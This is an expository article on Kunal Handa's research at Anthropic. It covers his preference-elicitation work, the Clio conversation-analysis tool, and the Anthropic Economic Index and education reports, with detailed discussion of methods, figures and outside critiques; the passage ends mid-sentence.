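# Kunal Handa and the Anthropic Economic Index

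## Handa's early research and the Clio analysis tool, 2022–2024

Kunal Handa is an AI researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He is joint first author of the February 2025 paper that began the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and public datasets on how people use Claude across the economy. He did this work on the company's Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI affects people individually and collectively, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page.

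Only the company that runs an AI system can see directly what people ask it to do. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), outside researchers can read the analyses that AI labs publish, which often address the labs' questions rather than the researchers' own, or study public collections of chats, which skew toward casual use. This skew can be large. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared Claude conversations with WildChat, a public set of about a million chats collected by offering free access to OpenAI's models, and found that a large share of WildChat consisted of people wanting prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Outsiders therefore cannot easily match a lab's own usage study, and they have to take more of it on trust because they cannot see the underlying conversations.

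Handa studied linguistics and computer science as an undergraduate at Brown University, where he worked with Ellie Pavlick and Chen Sun. He also lists on his website two summers with language and cognition groups at Stanford, under Diyi Yang, Dora Demszky and Noah Goodman. In 2023 he began an MSc by Research at Oxford under Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, in the machine learning group OATML, before joining Anthropic.

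One of the Stanford projects was about requests that can be read in more than one way. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a benchmark of six sentence-sorting tasks in which every sentence has two features that could explain its label. If "The duck is in the canyon" gets an X, the rule might be about animals or about outdoor places, and it takes a clear instruction or more examples to settle which. Given up to twenty examples, the best OpenAI models of 2022 trained on human feedback picked out the intended rule more often than the human participants did, though the humans may have tired. A model of similar size without that training did much worse. Fine-tuning it on 272 ambiguous examples raised its performance to match theirs on tasks it had not been trained on, while similar examples without the ambiguity gave no improvement. Handa's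 next project also dealt with working out what a person wants from too little information.

### Choosing the next question

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) studied how a system can ask people better questions about their preferences. Language models could already conduct such interviews, but their questions were often repetitive or uninformative. Bayesian optimal experimental design, an older statistical approach, picks the most informative question available, but someone must first supply a fixed list of relevant features. Handa and his colleagues combined the two in a method called OPEN, which they tested on recommending news articles.

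GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, first lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A person's preferences then become ten weights, one for each feature. An article's score is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. The chance that the person picks article *a* over article *b* depends only on the gap between the two scores:

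P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of *a* − score of *b*))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a lead of 2.2 about 90%.

The weights are unknown at the start, so OPEN keeps a sample of guesses, called personas. Each persona is a full set of ten weights drawn from bell curves centred on zero, with wider curves for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher. Each candidate question compares two options, and each option combines two of the ten features, which makes 45 possible options and 990 distinct pairs. For each question, OPEN computes the expected information gain, which is the current uncertainty about the weights minus the uncertainty that would remain after the answer, averaged over the answers the person might give. The gain is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

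In a simplified case with two equally likely preference profiles, a science lover and a celebrity-news lover, the uncertainty is exactly one bit. If the first type answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and the second type 10% of the time, either answer moves the odds from 50/50 to 90/10. That leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the question yields about 0.53 bits. If the two types would instead say "yes" 60% and 40% of the time, the odds move only to 60/40, about 0.97 bits remain, and the question yields about 0.03 bits. The first question therefore yields roughly eighteen times as much information as the second.

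Once OPEN has found the best pair, GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question and writes a sample article for each option. After the person chooses, OPEN gives more weight to the personas likely to make the same choice. It then fits a new bell curve to the reweighted set, draws fresh personas from it, and starts the next round.

Handa and colleagues tested six versions of the system on 255 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, with 39 to 48 people per version. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real New York Times articles. A version scored higher the more its predictions improved on their starting accuracy and the earlier the improvement came.

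The full OPEN system performed best. When GPT-4 read the same questions and answers and made the predictions itself, it did worse than the weighted personas. Predictions also improved less when GPT-4 chose the pairwise questions. People who saw the raw feature lists instead of questions worded by GPT-4 specified their preferences significantly less well, and one reported being "thoroughly confused". Another baseline used open-ended questions. Belinda Li and colleagues had tried this method in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) and suggested adding explicit measures of uncertainty. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than pairwise ones, but not as well as the full system.

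The paper plots these scores as bars without printing values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps. The evidence is also narrow. It covers one subject, one fixed list of features and one language model, and the comparison with prompting applies to GPT-4 as it stood in early 2024. A side finding may apply more widely. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features themselves, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly compared with the weights that OPEN had learned. People's reported preferences can differ from their choices, which is one reason to record what people do with AI as well as survey them about it.

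### How Clio works

The preference paper, from March 2024, lists Handa at Oxford. He was third author of the December 2024 paper on Clio, a tool that uses Claude to summarise and group large numbers of conversations and reports only aggregated results. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Joint first authors Alex Tamkin and Miles McCain had different roles: Tamkin proposed the idea and led the project, and McCain built the system at scale. Handa ran the experiments on high-level uses of Claude and contributed to the safety and multilingual experiments and to the writing.

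Much like OPEN, Clio uses a language model to turn unstructured text into something a simple numerical procedure can handle. One of the paper's examples illustrates the stages with a WildChat conversation in which a user wants a caption for a short clip on why local small businesses should use video marketing.

Clio first extracts facets, which are single attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code computes some of them, such as the number of turns. For the others, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) reads the transcript and answers a set question, such as what the user's overall request is. The answer must be at most two sentences long and leave out all proper nouns, including names and places. The summary of the caption request mentions the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses but omits the video. This is a small loss, but Clio then groups conversations using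 only their summaries.

A separate model then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. The k-means algorithm sorts the summaries into *k* groups. It places *k* centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. *k* can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they would help abusers judge how much coordinated activity they could carry out without it forming its own cluster.

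Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, then names each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 near neighbours from outside it, and writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that sets the group apart. The caption request is in a cluster about creating engaging social media captions.

Thousands of clusters are too many to read, so Clio builds a hierarchy. It embeds the cluster names and splits them into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude then proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent category and renames the parents to fit the clusters they received. The number of clusters shrinks by a constant ratio at each level, so a three-level hierarchy that goes from 1,000 clusters to 10 has 100 in the middle. The caption request ends up under digital marketing strategies and content. Tamkin and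 colleagues put the cost of the whole process at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

Clio uses four privacy safeguards. Claude is instructed to omit private details, first from the summaries and then from the cluster descriptions. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Claude then scores each remaining description from 1 (it could single out a person) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and Clio removes the clusters that contain private information. These safeguards do not provide a mathematical guarantee like that of differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about one individual. Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to a system that writes free text, and relied on multiple safeguards and testing instead.

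These safeguards are for research. When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to look for abuse, they switch off the size thresholds and the final audit, and a small authorised group can trace results back to accounts. This let them find a network of accounts generating keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

In his own experiments, Handa applied the research version to a million conversations from October 2024, all from Claude's free and individual paid plans. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. Writing, research and education each made up between 6% and 10%. This analysis is the closest thing to an early version of the Economic Index, though its categories came from the data and were not linked to occupations or wages.

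### How far to trust it

Tamkin and colleagues checked the stages by hand and then ran the whole system on synthetic conversations that Claude had written on topics they specified.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, read by staff | 200 conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% accurate |
| Cluster membership, read by staff | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | about 3% misplaced |
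| Whole system, ordinary topics | 19,476 synthetic conversations, 20 topics | 94% in the right topic (5% by chance) |
| Whole system, concerning topics | 19,488 synthetic conversations, 18 topics | 84% in the right topic |
| Privacy scoring | 1,237 descriptions, about half with invented private details | 98% accurate |

Accuracy on ordinary topics varied little across the 15 languages tested, from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English.

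The 94% figure measures only how well Clio sorted conversations into the 20 correct top-level topics, which the researchers had given it. They judged by eye the topics Clio found unaided and considered them mostly reasonable, with some odd groupings (many questions about geopolitics landed in a cluster that also covered troubleshooting technology). The test conversations were also tidier than real ones because each was written around one topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, yet each goes into a single cluster.

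The same appendix limits the 2024 accuracy figures to facets about a conversation's topic. This restriction matters for much of the later work, because the figures do not cover facets in which Claude judges its own behaviour or the user's emotional state. Studies that rely on such judgements need their own checks. The wording of the question also matters, because Claude will produce an answer for every conversation, even when the text contains no relevant evidence.

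Claude marked roughly 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions as containing private information. (The sample was 5,000 conversations according to the paper's text and 25,000 according to its table of runs.) The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote and scored the descriptions, which weakens the test because it could fail to recognise the same private detail twice. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that failures at different stages could coincide.

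Outside researchers Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz showed in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), using a local copy of Clio, that a determined attacker could sometimes recover private details about a person despite all its privacy layers. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is exploring further protections, but considers such an attack impractical against the live system. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks with newly released Clio data, and the team could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. The two results are compatible, because failing to identify users in particular published data does not show that the method is safe against every attacker.

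Clio also analyzes only conversations, so it cannot show what people do afterwards or establish what a user really intended. The Clio paper recommended surveys and qualitative studies to fill this gap, and Anthropic later built Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that questions people directly. Cluster sizes also vary, because two runs on the same conversations produce different groupings. Anthropic now advises researchers who want to know how common something is to sort conversations into fixed categories instead. The February 2025 paper had already done this, using a list of work tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

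## The February 2025 paper on the work tasks people bring to Claude

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched Claude conversations to tasks in O*NET, a database that links each task to one or more occupations and gives each occupation's typical pay and training. This let the researchers see which kinds of jobs people's uses of Claude resemble.

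Tamkin and Handa were joint first authors. Tamkin proposed the idea and led the design of the methods and analysis. Handa led the experiments and implementation and made core contributions to the methods. Miles McCain built the technical infrastructure and worked with Handa on the system that assigns conversations to tasks. In Marginal Revolution's *Which economic tasks are performed with AI?*, the economist Tyler Cowen called the paper "very impressive" and named Handa as lead author, though Tamkin shared that role equally.

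### From a conversation to an occupation

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, first classified each conversation with a yes-or-no question: "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" Only those marked "yes" went further. The word "possibly" makes this a loose filter. Deep Ganguli, who leads the Societal Impacts team, described it more strictly in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, as keeping "only conversations that are actually about work".

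Next, Claude had to find the O*NET task that best fit each conversation. The full list of 19,530 tasks was too long for Claude to read at once, so Handa and McCain arranged the tasks in a tree, using the same procedure Clio uses to group its clusters. The tree has 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and the original tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude picks one of the 12 broad categories, then one of the 40 or so categories beneath it, then one of the 40 or so tasks beneath that. Each of these choices is easy, but if Claude picks the wrong broad category, it can no longer reach the right task.

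The prompt's question is which task the assistant performed, so the label describes Claude's part in the conversation, not the user's job. In one of the paper's examples, a person's game keeps crashing because the computer has too little memory. The matching task is modifying software to suit new hardware, which belongs to a computing occupation whether or not the player can program.

Many conversations fit more than one task. Handa and colleagues tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation, got similar results, and reported the simpler version with one task per conversation. They then dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, mainly for privacy.

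Finally, they grouped the conversations by occupation, dividing those about a shared task equally among the occupations that share it, regardless of how many people work in each. For example, 300 conversations about a task shared by three occupations count as 100 for each.

### Which jobs the conversations resembled

Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of use. In its launch post, Anthropic (2025) set the shares beside those of the US workforce:

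| Occupational group | Share of Claude use | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 37.2% | 3.4% |
| Arts, design, sports, entertainment and media | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Transportation and material moving | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Computing tasks were about eleven times as common in the conversations as computing jobs are in the workforce, although the conversations came from users worldwide and the workforce figure covers only one country. The arts and media share is mostly writing and editing.

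The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin reviewed the paper in *Claude Just Refereed the Anthropic Economic Index*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors recorded as Anthropic released Claude 3.7. The low figure for office work surprised them, because models could already do much of the form-filling. Fradkin suspected that employers were keeping workers from using the models, and mentioned the restrictions at the hospital where his mother works. The figure may also be low because the sample left out business accounts, where some of this work may take place.

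Handa and colleagues also calculated the share of each occupation's tasks that passed the cut-off. About 36% of occupations had some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11% in at least half, and 4% in at least three quarters. Physical therapists were at the 25% mark, with conversations covering research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. Foreign language and literature teachers reached 75%, with use in planning courses but not in keeping student records.

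Claude was used for at least a tenth of the tasks in 57% of occupations. The paper compares this with a 2023 forecast by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80% of US workers, and describes current adoption as lower than predicted. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts occupations and the other counts workers. If an economy had 900 cashiers and 100 translators, and AI was used only for the translators' tasks, half of its occupations would be affected but only a tenth of its workers. The forecast also estimated what models could do, whereas the new figure is based on tasks that at least five accounts had tried.

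*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* draws on a population survey, which can count workers directly. In more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half of workers use it. A task can therefore appear in Claude's data long before most people who do it for a living use AI for it.

Use was highest in occupations in the top quarter of wages, such as computer programmers and web developers. It was low at both ends of the wage scale, for example among shampooers and obstetricians. O*NET also sorts occupations into five "job zones" by the preparation they require, and use again peaked below the top zone. Zone 4, where most jobs need a bachelor's degree, accounted for 54% of use and 36% of occupations. Zone 5, which includes lawyers, pharmacists and biologists, accounted for 19% of use and 33% of occupations. Handa and colleagues suggest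 that physical work, regulation and sensitive information may limit use in the most specialised jobs.

Both patterns largely reflect the popularity of coding, since software jobs pay well and usually require a degree. A parallel Microsoft study, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker link with pay. It analysed 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot and scored each occupation on how widely and successfully people used AI for its activities. Weighted by employment, the correlation between that score and wages was only 0.13, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

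### Five ways of working with Claude

The task alone does not show how much of it the person handed over. Economists distinguish automation, in which technology replaces human labour, from augmentation, in which it makes people more capable. To measure the balance between the two, Handa and colleagues had Claude label each conversation with its most frequent collaboration pattern.

| Pattern | Group | Share | Example |
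|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | 27.8% | A user asks Claude to put technical documentation into a standard format |
| Feedback loop | Automation | 14.8% | A user pastes in an error from a script, tries Claude's fix, and returns with the next error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | 31.3% | A user has Claude draft a marketing strategy, then asks for concrete metrics |
| Learning | Augmentation | 23.3% | A user asks how neural networks work |
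| Validation | Augmentation | 2.8% | A user has written a database query and asks Claude to check its logic |

Overall, 57.4% of conversations were augmentation and 42.6% were automation. Directive conversations were mostly requests for writing, along with business emails and schoolwork such as geometry proofs. Feedback loops were almost all about code, and validation was almost all about translation.

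Claude could also answer "None", and its instructions were to do so liberally. The five published shares add up to 100%, so they cover only the conversations in which Claude found a pattern.

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart, as Fradkin pointed out. Both involve many turns, but in a feedback loop the user mainly reports what happened when they tried Claude's answer, while in task iteration the user suggests ways to improve it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios that the distinctions between delegating a task and passing it back and forth "are subtle and emerging right now".

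The headline figure of 57% augmentation depends heavily on counting feedback loops as automation. Counting them as augmentation, without relabelling any conversations, would raise the figure to 72%. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counts them this way and finds 78.7% augmentation in the Index's public data. It describes this as consistent with Anthropic's original analysis, although Anthropic had counted feedback loops as automation. The gap between 72% and 78.7% probably arises because the paper analyses patterns task by task, so a rare task can weigh as much as a common one.

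In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the economists Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) use the Index's data on which tasks AI performs but define automation differently, by whether a person checks the result. If a data scientist asks for a report and the AI runs an analysis to produce it, the analysis counts as automated because nobody checks it separately, while the report counts as augmented because the data scientist reviews it. Even a one-line directive request is then augmentation if the user checks the answer, and a transcript often cannot show whether the user did.

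Handa and colleagues acknowledge that the true share of augmentation could be higher than 57%, because users may edit Claude's answers outside the chat window. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks for a complete memo and then rewrites it. People can also accept a draft unread after several rounds of changes, which would lower the true share.

Benzell accepted the five patterns but objected "deeply" to the names of the two groups. He thought "automation" should mean a fall in demand for labour, which the style of a conversation cannot reveal. He pointed to the cotton gin, which mechanised the slow work of removing seeds from cotton but made American cotton so competitive that demand for enslaved labour in the South rose sharply. Benzell preferred to read the 57% as conversations in which users contribute more of their own thinking. Fradkin doubted even that, since someone who asks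 Claude to format a document has presumably written it. Benzell's objection is sound as far as employment is concerned, because the labels describe how people use a chatbot and any effect on jobs needs separate evidence.

### Whose conversations these were

The main results come from a single week, 16 to 23 December 2024. They cover Claude's free and individual paid plans but exclude business plans and the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Fradkin considered the API's exclusion a serious gap because much professional use goes through it. Handa and colleagues concede that the week may be unrepresentative and that API use quite likely differs. They call the results "an imperfect snapshot". Anthropic planned to repeat the measurement every six months.

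The abstract describes an analysis of "over four million" conversations, but none of the five main analyses used more than one million. A separate robustness check used about 2.8 million. The sample sizes of the main analyses add up to 4.5 million, but three of them give the same size and the same week, so they probably share one sample. Benzell and Fradkin assumed that Claude had labelled all four million conversations by task and pattern.

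Counting user accounts instead of conversations gave almost the same distribution across occupational groups, so any habit programmers have of opening many short chats while debugging does not explain why computing dominates.

A better explanation is that Claude attracted people who write code. Anthropic itself noted that it advertised Claude for coding and did not regard the sample as representative of AI use in general. The paper also contains some evidence for this explanation. Handa and colleagues found that people used Claude 3.5 Sonnet more for software and the older Claude 3 Opus more for creative writing and course design. If the mix of tasks differs between two models from one company, it can differ more between companies. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that programming made up a relatively small share of ChatGPT use. Their figures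 include personal chats that the Claude study tried to screen out, so the comparison is not exact.

Screening did not remove all of those chats. In a further check, Handa and colleagues had Claude rate how likely each remaining conversation was to be work, coursework or personal use. About 23% were not work, and coursework made up 5% to 10%, depending on how strict the definition was. The other 77% includes conversations that were only "possibly" work.

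Benzell regarded this as the paper's biggest weakness. A player fixing a crashing game is "troubleshooting his consumption", he said, and the title should drop the word "economic". Handa and colleagues reply that most non-work chats still correspond to something people do for pay. Planning one's own diet resembles a dietitian's work, and planning a trip resembles a travel agent's. Fradkin had some sympathy for this view and recalled the economist Hal Varian's argument that people who repair an appliance using a YouTube video create value that official statistics miss. But he still wanted a survey asking users whether they were at work, or a separate analysis of paying subscribers. The reply justifies counting these conversations as economically relevant, but not treating them as evidence of how workers in an occupation use AI.

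O*NET limits what the study can find because it is a US list of existing tasks, which leaves out work specific to other countries and any new work that AI creates. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this and note that Clio's open-ended clustering could detect new kinds of work as they appear.

Many O*NET entries also combine several activities. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) argue that this often makes it hard to tell which part of a task is relevant. For example, one network-support task covers both diagnosing faults and replacing defective components. A conversation about the diagnosis counts towards the whole entry, even though Claude cannot replace a component. To avoid this, Cai and colleagues split the database into about 16,000 simpler activities.

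Tomlinson and colleagues instead used 332 broader work activities and assigned every one that fitted. They argue that tasks tied to particular occupations make it harder to see what AI can do across many jobs. They also labelled the user's goal separately from the AI's action. In 40% of conversations the two sets of labels did not overlap, which suggests that a single label for the assistant's task misses much of what the person was doing.

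### How often the labels were right

The researchers checked the labels by hand using chats that users had submitted with feedback, which Anthropic's privacy policy lets staff read. Reviewers judged 150 task assignments and found 95.3% acceptable at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of individual O*NET tasks. They also checked 150 labels for the collaboration pattern and agreed that Claude had chosen the best one 90.7% of the time.

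Benzell thought 150 checks were too few for a study of this size. Fradkin would have asked for more as a referee, but expected Claude to do the job well and thought privacy was a good reason to check fewer chats. A random sample of 150 would give a tolerable margin of error of roughly five percentage points. Selection is the more serious problem, because the checked chats came from people who sent feedback, and they may use Claude differently from those who do not. Handa and colleagues acknowledged this but considered the feedback chats more reliable than public datasets.

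The reviewers also judged labels that Claude had already chosen, which can be more lenient than choosing labels independently. Tomlinson and colleagues compared their model's labels with people's own, using kappa, a statistic on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.40 between the model and the human labellers, and only about 0.51 among the labellers. Raw agreement was above 90%, because most of the 332 activities did not apply to any given conversation. These figures come from a different task list and a different model, but they show that raw agreement can be high despite real disagreement, and that people find such categories ambiguous.

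The 9.3% error rate for collaboration patterns is large compared with augmentation's lead over automation. If every error were an automation conversation wrongly labelled as augmentation, the true share of augmentation would be 57.4 minus 9.3, or about 48%; if every error ran the other way, it would be about 67%. Neither extreme is likely, because some errors, such as mistaking learning for validation, leave the split unchanged, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. But Handa and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of the errors, so the checks cannot confirm that augmentation was in the majority.

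Errors in assigning conversations to tasks matter most for the figures on depth, where a task counts if it has at least 15 conversations. Benzell asked how meaningful such a low threshold could be when 14% of the assignments were wrong. In a sample of one million, that rate implies at most 140,000 misplaced conversations, or about seven per task if they were spread evenly. That is below the threshold, but errors are likely to concentrate in tasks that resemble popular ones, and some of those tasks could reach 15 through errors alone. Fradkin suggested repeating the count with thresholds of 100 or 1,000. In a larger sample, more tasks would also reach a fixed threshold even if nobody changed how they used Claude, so the 36% and 4% figures hold only for a sample of this size.

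A count of conversations also does not show whether Claude's help was any good. Fradkin wanted a measure of success, because people may try something 15 times, fail and give up. Microsoft's study included such a measure, and later Index reports added their own.

In the robustness check, led by McCain, Clio first grouped the 2.8 million conversations into clusters without using O*NET or the screening question, and Claude then matched whole clusters to tasks. For broad occupational groups, the results correlated with the original ones at 0.95 or higher, whatever the cluster size. The lowest correlation was 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. Handa and colleagues attribute the drop to near-duplicate tasks in O*NET, such as several debugging tasks that are worded differently. Both methods rely on Claude's judgement and on the same tree, so they could share some mistakes. Even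 so, the finding that computing makes up a large share looks reliable for this group of users, but the ranking of individual tasks depends heavily on the method.

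## Studies of students, educators, values and emotional support, April–August 2025

Coursework was a small part of the February paper. In WYSU's NPR story *Research, curriculum and grading*, Anthropic's education lead Drew Bent says that education made up two of the top four uses of Claude in data from late 2024. That finding led Anthropic to publish separate reports on university students in April 2025 and university teachers in August.

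Handa and Bent share the main credit for the student and educator reports. On his website, Handa lists himself and Bent as equal contributors to the student report, *How University Students Use Claude*. Bent's name comes first on the educators' report, but according to its acknowledgements, the two designed and ran the experiments and wrote the text together.

### Finding the students

Anthropic does not ask users about their occupation, so the researchers inferred who was a student. They started with about a million conversations held over 18 days from free and individual paid accounts with university email addresses. According to The Hechinger Report, they kept those in which the person seemed to want help with schoolwork, studying, a new concept or academic research. That left 574,740 conversations.

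University staff have the same kind of email address as students, and they also do research and learn new concepts, so some of them probably passed the filter. The clearest sign is in the conversations about education as a subject, 74.4% of which were requests to create something, chiefly lesson plans and teaching materials, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. Trainee teachers write lesson plans too, but ZDNET's *The tasks college students are using Claude AI for most* (2025) describes this group as likely to include working teachers. In *Anthropic Education Report*, Downes suspected a wider problem because the examples of collaborative use looked to him "suspiciously like teaching tasks". Anthropic acknowledges that it may have counted some staff as students. If Downes is right, real students collaborate with Claude less than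 the published figures suggest.

Computing dominated the students' conversations, as it had in the February paper. A newsletter by jeannebealaw, *How University Students Are (Really) Using Generative AI*, compares each subject's share of the conversations with its share of US degrees. Computer science had 36.8% of the conversations and 5.4% of the degrees, while business had 8.9% of the conversations and 18.6% of the degrees. Health and the humanities were also underrepresented.

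Some of this gap comes from computing students' enthusiasm for AI in general. BLOG@CACM's *Students in Advanced Computational Fields Are Accelerated Early Adapters of Generative AI* describes a survey at the Technion, an Israeli university. Among first-year students, 16% of those in computing-heavy fields said they used AI constantly, compared with 15% in other sciences and engineering. Among fourth-years, the figures were 43% and 21%, a twofold difference. Computer science, however, was almost seven times as common in Claude's data as among US degrees. The two ratios measure different things, but the much larger one probably also reflects Claude's popularity with programmers.

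The low business share may already be out of date. Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) reports that the share of business students who regularly use AI rose from 6.2% to 29% in three years, according to research from American University's Kogod School of Business.

### Direct and collaborative requests

Handa, Bent and their colleagues sorted students' conversations with Claude by whether the student wanted to solve a problem or create some output, and by whether the student asked for the result directly or worked towards it in dialogue. They did not reuse the five collaboration patterns from the Economic Index.

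| | Solving problems | Creating output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Getting answers to multiple-choice questions on machine learning; asking what a concept means | Getting a study guide; having a text reworded to get past a plagiarism detector |
| Collaborative | Going through probability homework with explanations | Improving an essay over several drafts |

Each of the four styles made up 23% to 29% of conversations, and the two direct styles together made up about 47%. Science and mathematics students mostly brought problems to solve, often in dialogue. Humanities, business and health students split their use between direct and collaborative requests.

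The 47% is close to the 43% of conversations that the February paper classed as automation, but the two figures measure different things. A single question to Claude about how neural networks work counts as learning, a form of augmentation, in the Index, but as a direct request in the student report.

The obvious worry about direct requests is cheating. In *Anthropic on how university students are using generative AI* (2025), an economics lecturer ranks the four styles by how likely they are to involve it, from direct output creation (most likely) to collaborative problem solving (least likely). The ranking is plausible, but the lecturer notes exceptions at both ends. A direct question can replace a web search, and the lecturer encourages students to put such questions to the course's own AI tutor. Students can also use a long collaboration to disguise a copied essay.

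A transcript rarely shows whether a student is cheating. *The tasks college students are using Claude AI for most* quotes Anthropic's point that the same direct request could come from a student cheating on a take-home exam or from one checking answers to a practice test. Whether a collaborative conversation breaks the rules may also depend on the course. A request to evade plagiarism detection is stronger evidence of cheating, but the report gives examples of such requests without a count.

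### Who does the thinking

The researchers also classified the conversations by the kind of thinking Claude did, using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills from lowest to highest as remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Creating accounted for 39.8% and analysing for 30.2%, compared with 10.9% for applying, 10.0% for understanding and 1.8% for remembering.

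Handa, Bent and their colleagues warned that AI could become "a crutch for students" and hold back the basic skills that advanced thinking requires. The economics lecturer found this result more worrying than the direct requests and suggested that comparative advantage might explain it. Even if AI outperforms a student at every level, the student may gain most by giving AI the tasks where its lead is largest and doing the rest.

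But the labels don't show what the student did. A conversation gets the same label whether Claude creates a practice quiz, whose answers the student then has to remember, or a finished essay, for which the student may do no thinking at all. Practice questions are part of the largest category of student requests, at 39%, which also includes editing essays and summarising material.

Finding out whether students learn less with AI requires testing them later without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews experiments that did this and argues that no amount of chat data can answer the question. In one trial of about a thousand high-school mathematics students, those with access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later unaided exam. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores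 by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam.

In a more encouraging trial of 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Participants who had asked it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been stronger or more motivated students.

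If explanations do help, the line between direct and collaborative requests is in the wrong place for judging learning. A single request for an explanation counts as direct, although it resembles the kind of use associated with better scores, while a long exchange in which Claude solves the homework step by step counts as collaborative. Handa, Bent and their colleagues acknowledged that the probability homework, though classed as collaborative, "still offloads significant thinking to the AI". Fan proposes linking consenting students' chat records to their results on later tests without AI, while varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints or feedback.

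The Hechinger Report concluded from the Claude data and a laboratory experiment that many students let AI do important thinking for them. The experiment, with 117 students in China, gives this some support because students who had ChatGPT improved their essays most but learned no more about the topic than the others. The Claude data show only that students asked for work that could have replaced their own thinking.

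Researchers can at least use surveys to ask students why they use AI, although students may not remember or admit everything. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that more than 80% of students at a selective US college used AI for academic work. Students mostly used it to support their learning, for example through explanations and feedback, but also to automate tasks such as writing essays. The same two economists ran the trial with 211 participants.

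*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026), a later report in Anthropic's education series, examined whether people check what Claude gives them. Kristen Swanson led the report, and Handa was not a co-author. It analysed 9,830 conversations from Claude users in general during one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something such as a document, app or code, users gave more detailed instructions but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. They may have checked the results elsewhere, for instance by running the code. People built on earlier answers in 85.7% of the conversations, but the sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so this figure does not show that direct requests have become rare since 2025.

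### University teachers and grading

*How Educators Use Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used a much stricter filter, keeping only conversations about tasks specific to an educator's job, such as writing a syllabus or grading assignments. About 74,000 conversations from 11 days in late May and early June 2025 qualified, roughly 1.5% of those from higher-education addresses. Few students are likely to have passed this filter, but it also removed most of teachers' more general uses of Claude. The researchers separately surveyed 22 faculty members at Northeastern University, all early adopters of AI, who said they spent an average of 29% of their AI time on their own learning, a use that the conversation data cannot show.

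Anthropic did not disclose how many professors the conversations came from. WYSU cites a survey by the consulting firm Tyton Partners in which about 30% of instructors used generative AI daily or weekly in 2025, up from 4% in spring 2023.

Developing curricula made up 57% of the conversations, academic research 13% and assessing students 7%. Some teachers had Claude build interactive materials for their classes, including chemistry simulations, escape-room games and quizzes with automatic feedback. One Northeastern professor said such materials had previously taken too much time to make.

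The researchers also matched the conversations to O*NET tasks for university teachers and administrators, and combined similar tasks into 12 groups. Their figures for seven of these groups give the following shares of automation:

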